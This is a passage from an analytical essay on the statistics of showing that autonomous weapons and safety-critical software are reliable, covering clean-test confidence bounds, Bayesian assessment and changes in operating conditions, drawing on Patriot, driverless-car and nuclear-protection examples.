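The exercise also produced little evidence about how well machines choose targets. Soldiers identified targets themselves from the video, and the military required a human decision for each attack with the Bolt-M. According to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, which retells the Wall Street Journal's account, soldiers flew the drones for short periods and did not make full use of their autonomous functions. Any of these drones could have had a fault in target selection that the trial was unlikely to reveal.

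### Why accident records give no failure rate

Two of eleven engagements were wrong, a rate of 18% that the Army considered unacceptable. The same two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 coalition flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, which would put the rate of fatal misidentification at about one in a million or lower. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A pilot needs the risk per flight, while a commander deciding whether to trust a launch needs the share of launches that are mistaken.

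Even the 18% is very uncertain. If every engagement had the same independent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, two out of eleven would give a 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 2% to about 52%. The engagements also were not alike, because the rules for launching changed between the first and second shootdowns.

For most weapons, nobody outside the armed forces can do even this much, because the number of engagements is secret or was never recorded. The count of successes may be unreliable too. After the 1991 war, the Patriot's project manager said it had succeeded against 70% of Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind the figure did not support it. The Patriots of that war had no built-in data recorders, and American units did not use the portable ones.

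Companies disclose figures selectively. Anduril said that thirteen Army units had flown its Ghost X reconnaissance drone for more than 1,200 hours in a year, but a failure rate cannot be calculated from flight hours without the number of failures. Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones but declined to comment on their performance.

The V-BAT, an uncrewed military aircraft made by Shield AI, is one of the few cases with both a crash count and flight hours. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13bn Silicon Valley military startup* (2026) found that it had crashed more than 50 times in 18 months. Shield AI said that the aircraft had flown 18,000 hours since 2019 and that mishaps are common in operations of this kind. If all those hours had fallen within the 18 months, the V-BAT would have crashed at least once every 360 hours on average. Some of the hours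 must have come earlier, so the true rate was higher. This minimum is useful, but it includes crashes from every cause and does not measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong target.

Secrecy also affects which failures the public can study. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot and the reports of the boards of inquiry are classified. Even with access to classified material, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. Most of the well-documented victims were soldiers or aircrew on the weapon owner's side, whose deaths a military can hardly avoid investigating. The airliner passengers killed in 1988 were an exception, since their deaths were known worldwide within hours. If an autonomous weapon destroys the wrong truck behind enemy lines, neither side may ever learn that a fault was responsible.

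The record shows that faults and known weaknesses have survived testing and killed people, and that a change in the conditions of use often exposes them. We cannot judge from it whether one weapon is safer than another, or whether weapons in general are getting safer. Scharre considers failures in complex systems inevitable over a long enough time, but a handful of accidents with mixed causes is too little evidence to estimate how long.

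Defenders of rapid trials object to counting trial failures against a weapon. Anduril told its critics that "we do fail … a lot", in thousands of tests a year by more than 200 engineers. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, published in War on the Rocks in June 2023, makes the argument more generally. Newspapers had reported that an AI drone "killed" its operator in an Air Force simulation. The simulation had never happened, but the article argues that it would have been a successful test if it had, because testing is meant to find such behaviour before a weapon reaches the field. If every published failure leads to calls to halt a project, developers will publish fewer of them.

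Finding failures in trials is useful, but the benefit depends on what is done about them. An armed force that reported no failures in its trials would deserve more suspicion than one that reported many. The recoiling launch tube hurt nobody because someone checked it first, and the Army's chief evaluators say that manufacturers do correct software problems between exercises. But the Patriot misclassified aircraft in tests, and three men still died when it shot down friendly aircraft in combat.

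Testing finds the frequent faults first, so if a weapon still fails often in trials, its rarer faults have probably not been found yet. Anduril said the Altius flew successfully two days after the checks found the launch-tube fault, but a single launch would very probably succeed even if the weapon had a fault that appears once in a hundred launches.

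## What testing without failure can prove

Three hundred successful launches in a row are better evidence about rare faults than a single success. Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each test engagement, independently of the other tests. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without failure is very unlikely, so testers who see one can rule out large values of p.

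The 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per test, p, is the value at which n tests without failure would have a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

For 300 clean engagements, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A weapon that failed 1% of the time would fail about 100 times in 10,000 engagements, and 300 clean tests cannot rule that out. The true number of failures may be far lower, or zero. The table shows how many clean tests other bounds require, and how long the tests for 95% confidence would take at ten a day.

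| Limit on failure probability | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for the 95% tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 820 years |

If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. It is now the value of p at which the probability of at most one failure is 5%, so the equation becomes (1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 = 0.05. This bound applies to the weapon with the fault still in it. If the testers repair the fault, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) recommends treating the result as a new program and counting only the tests since the repair.

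Testers who repair a weapon after a failure and restart the tests should disclose the earlier attempts. A weapon that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If the repairs don't lower its failure rate, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three 300-test campaigns.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence in a bound means a system worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being better than the bound. If an army tested twenty designs against a 1% failure bound, and all of them failed 1% of the time, about one would pass.

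A weapon that meets the 1% limit can still fail the test. If it fails once in 200 engagements, half the rate the limit allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 2,850 engagements. A developer who wants to prove a limit this way therefore needs a weapon much more reliable than the limit requires.

### What an observer with no prior belief can expect

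A commander may instead want to know how likely the weapon is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. To represent an observer who knows nothing, they give every possible failure rate equal weight. After t0 hours without failure, high rates lose most of their weight, because a system with such a rate would probably have failed by then. The chance of surviving another t hours, averaged over the rates with their new weights, is t0/(t0 + t).

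After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore see an even chance of another 1,000. The observer can be 90% sure of only the next 111 hours, and 99% sure of only the next ten. Nearly the same rule applies to separate engagements. After 300 clean tests, there is an even chance that the next 300 engagements will be free of failures, but only a 3% chance that the next 10,000 will be.

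Littlewood and Strigini concede that equal weights are rather unrealistic, since engineers nearly always know something about a system before testing it. But when the requirement is strict, most of the confidence has to come from that earlier knowledge. In one of their examples, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it completes a 1,000-hour test without failing. One observer who ends the test satisfied that the system meets the requirement must have started out believing that the chance was already 46%, so the test added only four percentage points.

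### A million years of testing

Civil aviation has some of the strictest reliability requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is then ten billion hours, so testers running a single unit would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 units they would wait 114 years, but fault-tolerant aircraft systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten.

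Even then, a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Getting a 95% confidence bound from a run with no failures would take about three times as long.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. A flight-control program that reads inputs ten times a second has 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour mission, so each input must be extremely unlikely to cause a failure. A system that receives one input an hour has only ten chances. If testers can run and check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for the first failure is over a million years for the flight-control program and about 32 years for the hourly system. It falls to 16 months at one input a day and 16 days at one a month.

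They warn against expecting too much from these figures. Engineers cannot choose how often a system has to act, and systems that act less often usually take longer to process each input. Checking whether an answer is right can also take longer than producing it.

The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, is an example of a system that rarely acts. It shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong, so its engineers care about the probability of failure on demand. They originally wanted a probability of one in 10,000 for the main, software-based part. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, which proved sufficient once engineers had re-examined the safety of the whole plant. After the station was licensed, engineers ran a statistical test of the software on the scale needed to show one in 10,000 at 99% confidence,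 which requires 46,000 demands without a failure.

### Whether a weapon engagement qualifies

A loitering munition attacks at most once, but testing it can still be slow. Its software reads its sensors many times during the flight, and some faults, like the hypothetical labelling fault, depend on the order of the readings. A test therefore has to reproduce the whole flight, or at least a long enough part of it. In the air, this takes as long as real use. A computer can simulate the flight faster, but then the result depends on how well the simulation matches the world.

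Weapons can also fail when nobody needs them to act. A ship's gun fails on demand if it doesn't fire at an incoming missile, but it could also fire at a passing airliner when it should do nothing, and this second kind of failure could happen in any hour on watch. The false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 appeared when no action was needed.

Testers also need hours in which the weapon watches civilian traffic, because a count of engagements does not capture the risk that it wrongly opens fire. To show that a gun does this less than once in 10,000 hours, they would need 30,000 hours without a wrongful firing, or about four months with ten guns running day and night. That is feasible for a gun on a test site, but much harder for a munition that has to stay in the air.

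Whole engagements therefore do not fit the exception well, but some parts of a weapon do. The munition's position check, for example, makes a simple decision from a few numbers, so testers can run it millions of times on an ordinary computer.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the clean-run formula to cars, treating each mile as a test. Driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than American drivers' 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

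That calculation assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

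Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe from fatal crashes by test-driving them before release. In December 2025, Phil Koopman wrote on a mailing list for safety engineers that their paper was dated and that later work had explored many limits to such calculations. Ladkin (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that neither the questions nor the arithmetic was dated, and that a Bayesian version would give similar results.

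Both have a point. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show how many miles a company can collect once its cars are in service. Waymo collected its 271 million driverless miles mainly by putting its cars into public service and updating them as faults appeared.

Makers of autonomous weapons cannot easily follow this route. Cars are driven every day, but munitions in storage add no operating experience. A weapon type's first thousand real engagements may take place in one month of war, before anyone has investigated the first few failures.

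### What the bound depends on

The 3/n bound requires independent tests. A team might fly 300 tests over ten days, with the same weather, targets and radio traffic throughout each day. In the worst case, every flight on a given day has the same outcome. The team then has only ten independent results, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%.

Salako and Zhao examine the limiting case, in which every test has the same outcome as the first. A system whose probability of failure is slightly above one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing, whether the testers ran ten tests or ten million.

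They also calculated how much confidence a cautious assessor should have if there is a 5% chance that outcomes tend to cluster. Confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because easy tests or unnoticed failures begin to seem a likelier explanation for an extremely long clean record than a good system. This is the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with the assessor's beliefs, not the most likely one. Preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor has some confidence that the software has no faults.

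The system must also stay the same throughout the tests and afterwards. At ten flights a day, 30,000 tests take eight years, and few armed forces would leave a weapon's software unchanged for that long, as the Patriot's wartime updates suggest. Retraining a target recogniser also means starting the tests again, unless the developers can show that the change does not affect the earlier results.

The mix of situations in the tests must match the operational profile. Three hundred flights without failure over empty desert give no useful bound on the failure rate along a busy coast.

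Finally, testers have to recognise a failure when it happens. If they notice only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean tests give a bound of 2% instead of 1%. If they record a success whenever the munition hits a transmitter, they will count a strike on a harbour radar as a success. In the Mojave exercise, manufacturers could not tell malfunctions from soldiers' mistakes, and such records are a poor basis for counting clean tests.

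### The case against such statistics

Some engineers reject these calculations for most software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the probability of failure usually changes from one run to the next, because programs store information. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter every time it runs. The counter returns to zero after 65,535, which causes a wrong output, so testers could see 65,535 correct runs and the next one would certainly fail.

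Another imaginary program cannot handle 29 February. If it had started running on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020.

Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up hours from many copies. A million copies running for an hour each total a million hours, but they do not show that any copy will work for two hours. The Patriot's clock error supports this objection because it mattered only after long running times.

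Defenders of the statistics can reply, correctly in principle, that these tests are badly chosen. Running time, date and stored values are part of the operational profile, and a test campaign that samples them properly would include long runs and leap days. But testers have to know that running time matters before they can vary it. Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant failure probability may be reasonable for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs.

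Civil aviation has largely avoided the argument. Its main software standard, DO-178C, prescribes how to develop and check software but does not assign it a failure rate, because the committee behind the standard did not trust the available methods for estimating one. Daniels and Tudor consider the results good. By their account, no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to the standard's previous version failed to meet its requirements. The software in the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had specification faults, meaning that it met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe.

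This record comes from decades of flying by thousands of aircraft, so it is not evidence for a new weapon just because the weapon follows a similar standard. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue more generally against rejecting probabilities. Anyone who claims that one set of practices is better than another has to show that it leads to fewer accidents, which is itself a claim about probability.

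### Where counting works

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) makes a practical case for measuring reliability. A team at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, where Ashmore worked, built an automatic test system and used it on a control algorithm already in service. The system ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. Showing with 99% confidence that the algorithm fails at most once in a million tests would take 4.61 million tests without a failure, or about four hours on one core.

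For a very small program, testers can try every possible input. Ashmore's example program takes three 8-bit whole numbers and three yes-or-no values, which makes about 134 million combinations. A 32-core computer could test them all in under four hours. Testing every input leaves no sampling error, so the testers do not need a confidence bound.

Ashmore also explains why even a rough estimate of the software's failure probability is useful. Suppose an accident happens if the software and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The backup fails with probability 0.01 and the third part with probability 0.00001. If engineers assume that the software practically never fails, they will spend their effort on the third part. But if the software fails with probability 0.01, independently of the backup, both fail with probability 0.0001, which is ten times the risk from the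 third part. The engineers would then be improving the wrong component.

Ashmore's claims depend on representative inputs, test hardware that matches the real hardware, and a reliable way to check each answer. They do not cover wrong requirements or mistakes in how the software and its users interact. For software that runs continuously, supporting a similar claim about failures per hour would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which he considers barely plausible.

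For the hypothetical munition, this approach suits the position check better than the target recogniser. Testers can run the recogniser on millions of pictures, but someone has to obtain and correctly label them. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made huge test campaigns possible, and that the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the method of judging the answers. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can afford to collect.

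### Choosing an acceptable level first

A weapon does not have to meet aviation's target, which makes sense for a large fleet that flies constantly. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An armed force can calculate its own limit in a similar way. If it expects a munition to make 1,000 attacks during its service life and would accept one wrong attack on average, the limit is one wrong attack in 1,000, and testers need about 3,000 clean tests. Whatever the number of expected attacks, testers need about three times as many clean tests to support a claim of no more than one wrong attack on average.

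This is realistic for an expensive missile that a navy may fire 50 times. A cheap drone that an army expects to use 100,000 times would need 300,000 tests, so the army would have to accept more wrong attacks or find other evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because users may accept more risk of accidents in return for the protection that advanced technology gives them against the enemy. This reasoning is persuasive for a ship's crew who rely on a gun to stop missiles. It is much weaker for civilians near a target, who share the risk of a failure but usually not the protection.

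*System Safety* (2012), the U.S. Department of Defense's safety standard, defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept without further precautions. It generally treats an accident as "improbable" if its probability is below one in a million. If an official adopted that figure as the limit for each engagement, testers would need three million engagements without a failure to show that a system met it.

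The same standard calls finding the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best". It therefore bases the amount of checking on the severity of a possible accident and the degree of control the software has. Its highest control category, "Autonomous", is for software that can cause an accident before anyone can safely intervene. If such an accident could kill someone, the developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. This work may remove faults, but it does not put a bound on the failure probability. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a summary that lists a 2023 revision of the standard, says developers must use this process to assess the hazards of autonomous weapon systems.

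Officials should choose the limit before testing begins, because afterwards they will be tempted to accept whatever limit the results support. They should also set separate limits for minor and catastrophic failures. If five of 300 test munitions fail to attack and none attacks a wrong target, the upper bounds are about 3.5% for missed attacks and 1% for wrong ones. The second figure is valid only if the tests included wrong targets as often as real flights would. If the test range had only military radars, a munition that could not recognise a civilian radar would still attack no wrong targets.

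## Adding earlier evidence and allowing for changed conditions

The 1% bound from 300 clean engagements is calculated without any earlier evidence. By the time a weapon reaches its final tests, its developers have usually run it for hundreds of hours while repairing faults and have worked on similar systems. They may also have flown an earlier version somewhere else. Using this evidence can tighten the bound or reduce the number of tests needed, but it requires new assumptions, which can be false in a different setting.

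### Counting the faults present at the start

The clean-run method discards all the testing done before the last repair. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a way to use that earlier testing. They start with N, the number of faults in the program when testing begins, and assume that testers remove each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure.

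A fault that causes r failures per hour has a probability of e^(−rt) of still being hidden after t hours of testing. It adds r to the failure rate until testers remove it, so its expected contribution after t hours is r × e^(−rt). This is small when r is large, because testers have almost certainly found the fault, and also when r is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure. The slope with respect to r, (1 − rt) × e^(−rt), is zero at r = 1/t, where the contribution reaches its maximum of 1/(et), with e about 2.718. N faults can therefore add at most N/(et) on average, whatever their rates.

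For 10 faults and 1,000 hours, the expected failure rate is at most 10/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.0037 an hour, which is one failure every 272 hours. This limit holds even if the testers repaired a fault in the final hour, whereas the clean-run method would then require them to start again.

This is a bound on an average, which is weaker than a 95% confidence bound. If all ten faults have the worst possible rate, one failure in 1,000 hours, each has a 37% chance of surviving the tests. On average 3.7 of them remain, but there is a 12% chance that six or more do, in which case the program fails at least 0.006 times an hour. Very strict targets also remain hard to reach, since getting the bound for ten faults below one failure per million hours would take 3.7 million hours of testing.

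The bound is only as accurate as the estimate of N. If the program started with 40 faults, the bound is 0.015 an hour instead of 0.0037. Engineers cannot count undiscovered faults, so they estimate N from the size of the program or from the faults found so far. Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that N was about one and a half times the number of known faults for a telephone exchange and two other programs. It is unclear what N would mean for a target recogniser, since its clusters of mistakes have no clear boundaries. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely small faults, in which testing and repair would not reduce the failure rate.

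Repairs that add faults also break the bound, at least for a while. If a repair at hour 990 introduces a new fault, that fault has had only ten hours of testing by hour 1,000. It can add as many as 1/(2.718 × 10), or 0.037, failures an hour, which is ten times the limit for all the original faults together. As testing continues, the new fault either causes a failure or proves to be rare, and the original bound becomes roughly right again. In one experiment that Bishop and Bloomfield used to check their theory, a single time to failure fell far below the prediction because of a faulty repair.

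The bound also rises with the number of failures testers need to diagnose each fault. If they need three, the bound is three times as high. This is a real worry with a munition that destroys itself and most of the evidence.

When its assumptions hold, the bound is usually too pessimistic, because it treats every fault as having the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield estimate that the error is less than a factor of ten for most realistic software. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the faults' rates follow a log-normal distribution.

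### Does the software have to be ultra-reliable?

Engineers can keep repairing faults after a system enters service, and one successful repair can remove a fault from every copy. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, uses this to argue that a fleet can be very safe even if nobody can show that its software is. If each failure has a probability p of leading to a successful repair, a fault causes 1/p failures on average before it is removed, so N dangerous faults cause at most N/p failures on average over the life of the fleet, whatever its size. Multiplying this limit by the chance that a failure leads to an accident gives an upper limit on the expected number of accidents.

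In an aviation example, Bishop assumes one dangerous fault, a 10% chance that a failure leads to a successful repair, and one accident for every 1,000 failures. If the airlines ground the fleet during each repair attempt, they can expect ten failures and 0.01 accidents in total. If they keep flying and each attempt takes three months, they can expect 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. With steady sales over five years, that comes to about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to aviation's target. Tests before service had shown only that the software failed less than once in 10,000 hours. Without repairs, Bishop's estimate would be 100 accidents per billion hours.

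Bishop calls the argument potentially controversial. Safety standards did not accept it when he wrote, and the first users may face a much higher risk than later ones. He suggests using it to support a main argument that the critical code has no dangerous faults.

The bound is much weaker for a loitering munition. The factor of 1,000 between failures and accidents comes from pilots and backup systems, which a munition mostly lacks. If half of its wrong selections end in a wrong attack and each repair has a 10% chance of success, a single fault leads to five wrong attacks on average, even if the army grounds all its munitions after every failure. An army at war may well refuse to do that, and if it launches ten munitions together, several could fail before anyone investigates the first. Bishop's suggestion to record more data so that engineers can diagnose failures still applies. If a munition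 transmitted its sensor readings until impact and this raised the chance of a successful repair to 50%, the expected number of wrong attacks would fall from five to one.

### Starting from a partial belief

Developers often have evidence for trusting a weapon that doesn't translate into a number of faults. For example, they may have checked a component thoroughly or used a process that has worked well before. Ordinary Bayesian statistics can include this evidence only if the assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend beliefs that detailed, and when tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on those details.

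*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor has to state only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets a certain target. Many priors, or complete sets of beliefs, are consistent with that statement. The assessor uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the system after the tests.

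For the munition, the assessor might be 90% confident that the chance of a wrong attack is at most one in 10,000 per flight, and have no view on how the other 10% is distributed. The army will accept the munition if the chance is no more than one in 100. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 100, because of all unacceptable munitions, one barely over the limit is the most likely to pass testing.

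After n clean flights, the assessor's confidence that the munition meets the army's limit is

0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n).

This reaches 95% confidence after 76 clean flights, compared with 300 for the clean-run method. If the army flies all 300 anyway, the assessor can be 95% confident of a limit of about 0.26% instead of 1%. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence in the target would need 517 clean flights to accept the 1% limit, so this method does not always reduce the number of flights needed.

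Zhao and colleagues made the same comparison for driverless cars. RAND had calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles to show this, and one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

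The obvious weakness is the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that proved to meet their targets after long use. They expect confidence to be highest for simple safety components that engineers can verify by conventional means. The munition's position check is such a component, but its target recogniser is not, and a new type of weapon has few predecessors to compare it with. A developer who wants approval also has an interest in starting with a high number, so someone else should choose it before the tests.

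The method also cannot make this assessor confident that the munition's failure rate is below one in 10,000, no matter how many flights it completes without failure, because the assessor's stated belief does not cover lower rates.

The least favourable prior also changes with the question. A commander might want to know the chance that the next 50 flights will all go well, rather than how confident to be in a limit. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the least favourable prior for questions of this sort, which differs from the one above. Zhao and colleagues show that using the least favourable prior for one question to answer another gives overly optimistic results.

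### Desert flights and town flights

All these calculations assume that every flight has the same chance of failure. Suppose 270 of the 300 clean flights were in open desert and 30 were in towns. The 1% bound still holds if one future flight in ten is in a town. For towns alone, only the 30 town flights count, and setting (1 − p)^30 equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 9.5%.

A munition that attacked the wrong target on one town flight in twenty would have a 21% chance of completing those 30 town flights without a failure. If it never failed in the desert, its overall failure rate in the trial would be only 0.5%, well within the 1% bound. If an army made half its flights in towns, the bound for an average flight would rise to about 4.8%. Lowering the bound for towns to 1% would take another 270 flights there without a failure.

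In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) makes this objection to any assessment based on a single failure rate, including conservative Bayesian inference. In his model, each driving condition has its own accident rate and its own share of the miles, and the assessor is uncertain about both. Accident-free miles in one condition lower the estimated accident rate for that condition only, while all the miles driven change the estimate of how often each condition occurs.

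In one of Popov's invented examples, a fleet of five cars drives 500 miles in five conditions without an accident. The assessor had expected the most dangerous condition to make up 10% of driving, but it accounts for 127 of the 500 miles, which raises its expected share to about 23%. The accident-free miles lower the estimated accident rate in that condition from 6.6 to 4.7 per 1,000 miles. This reduction is too small to offset the condition's larger share, so the average forecast for all driving rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles. Before the drive, the assessor was 41% confident that the overall rate was below two accidents per 1,000 miles. Popov's model lowers this confidence to 36%, while conservative Bayesian inference raises it to 54%.

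The result depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future driving. If the company deliberately sent its cars to difficult places, their routes don't show where customers will drive. Keeping the original shares and updating only the accident rates then improves the forecast to about two per 1,000 miles. Test teams often look for difficult conditions, so an assessor should take the expected mix of conditions from plans and records of use, not from the test schedule.

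Popov also assumes that clean miles in one condition provide no evidence about the others. He accepts that this may be hard to justify, since the same fault can cause accidents in several conditions. In a single-rate model, by contrast, a clean mile in any condition counts equally as evidence for all of them. The truth for most systems is probably in between. The munition's labelling fault, for example, could occur wherever two transmitters lie on nearly the same bearing, but transmitters line up this way far more often near a port than in a desert.

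He also complains that conservative Bayesian inference overreacts to accidents. With two accidents in the 500 miles, it gives about a 0.003% chance that the rate is below two per 1,000, while his model gives 34%. An assessor who has to reject almost any system after two failures will not find the method very useful for comparing systems that sometimes fail, even if, as defenders could answer, it is meant to be cautious.

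Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes that each car combine the whole fleet's accident record for each condition with its own record of where it drives. The maker could then warn or stop only those cars whose driving had become too risky. He says the method could also apply to drones. An army could pool the records of every unit's flights in towns, and a unit moving from desert to town could use them to recalculate its risk before its first launch there.

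### How the code itself can hide a change

Changed conditions matter partly because they make the program run different parts of its code. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) extends the fault-count bound to allow for this. Bishop assumes that each fault lies in one block of code, that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a faulty block causes failures in proportion to how often it runs.

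In his simplest example, a program runs an opening block and then one of two branches, with all three equal in length. During testing, 99% of runs take the first branch and 1% take the second. If runs in later use split evenly between the branches, the bound rises about 17-fold, because the second branch runs fifty times as often as it did in testing. If the testers had divided their runs equally, the bound would have stayed the same however later runs were split.

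Bishop then measured a program that decides whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. Testing it with mostly mid-range inputs and then using it with mostly extreme ones raised the bound 346-fold. When he spread the test inputs evenly over the range, use with mostly extreme inputs raised the bound by only 21%. Much of the program's code checks for extreme values, and the mid-range tests hardly exercised that code.

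Bishop acknowledges that these assumptions are crude, and he advises supplementing realistic tests with tests of the code they seldom run. For example, 270 desert flights might never run the munition's two-second labelling rule. The method suits a learned recogniser less well, because a neural network generally runs the same arithmetic on every picture, so a count of executed lines would be the same for a desert and a town.

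### When old evidence still counts

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and the conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, say one could reasonably object that this is too strict. A small change can greatly reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is still some evidence. They propose that assessors put a number on their confidence that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and use it in the calculation.

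Moving to easier conditions can justify confidence that the new conditions are no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer, when hazardous situations are less common. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add little because it cannot remove the assessor's 10% doubt about how summer compares with winter.

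An army that moves its munition from desert to town has no good reason to think the munition will work at least as well there, so the 270 desert flights add little to the evidence from the 30 town flights. If the army had made most of its test flights in towns, it would have a better case for using the munition in the desert. The case would still be incomplete, because heat could cause trouble that nobody had seen in a cooler town.

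Software updates are harder to judge, because developers intend every update to be an improvement. Zhao and colleagues also derived a formula for this case. After 300 clean flights, the assessor who was 90% confident that the munition met the one-in-10,000 target is over 99% confident that the chance of a wrong attack is within the 1% limit. The developers then update the software, and the table applies the formula to the new version.

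| Confidence that the update made nothing worse | Confidence in the 1% limit straight after the update | Further clean flights needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 0 |
| 95% | 94% | 24 |
| 90% | 88% | 95 |
| 80% | 77% | 176 |

The last two rows require more flights than the 76 that would have been enough for the original munition. Zhao and colleagues found the same with cars. After 69 million clean miles with one version, an assessor who was 80% confident that the next was no worse needed about 170 million more miles. The figure of 76 relied on 90% confidence that the original munition met a very strict target, but for the update the assessor has claimed only that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. An assessor with separate grounds for believing that the new version meets the target should include them.

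Flying the old version for longer does not solve the problem, because beyond a certain point a longer clean record increases the number of flights the new version needs. The record makes the old version look almost perfect, so the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the update made an excellent system worse.

An assessor's confidence should depend on what the update does. Salako and colleagues give the example of an added safety monitor that works independently and can only trigger the safe action. The new system can then fail dangerously only where the old one would have failed too. For the munition, a new check that can only cancel attacks should not cause any wrong attacks, but it could cause more missed ones. On a ship's gun, missed attacks may be the more dangerous failures. For an ordinary repair, the assessor's doubt should reflect how often similar repairs have made things worse.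 Retraining the target recogniser deserves less confidence than either, because it can change how the recogniser responds to any picture.

The enemy's behaviour can change while the weapon stays the same, for example if air-defence crews learn to trigger the labelling fault. The army cannot then claim that the new conditions are probably no worse, since the enemy chose them to be worse. If the new tactic only makes a familiar condition more common, the army can use Popov's approach to change that condition's share and recalculate. If testers never flew against the tactic, the 300 clean flights put no useful limit on how often it will succeed.

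## Simulation and the deliberate search for failures

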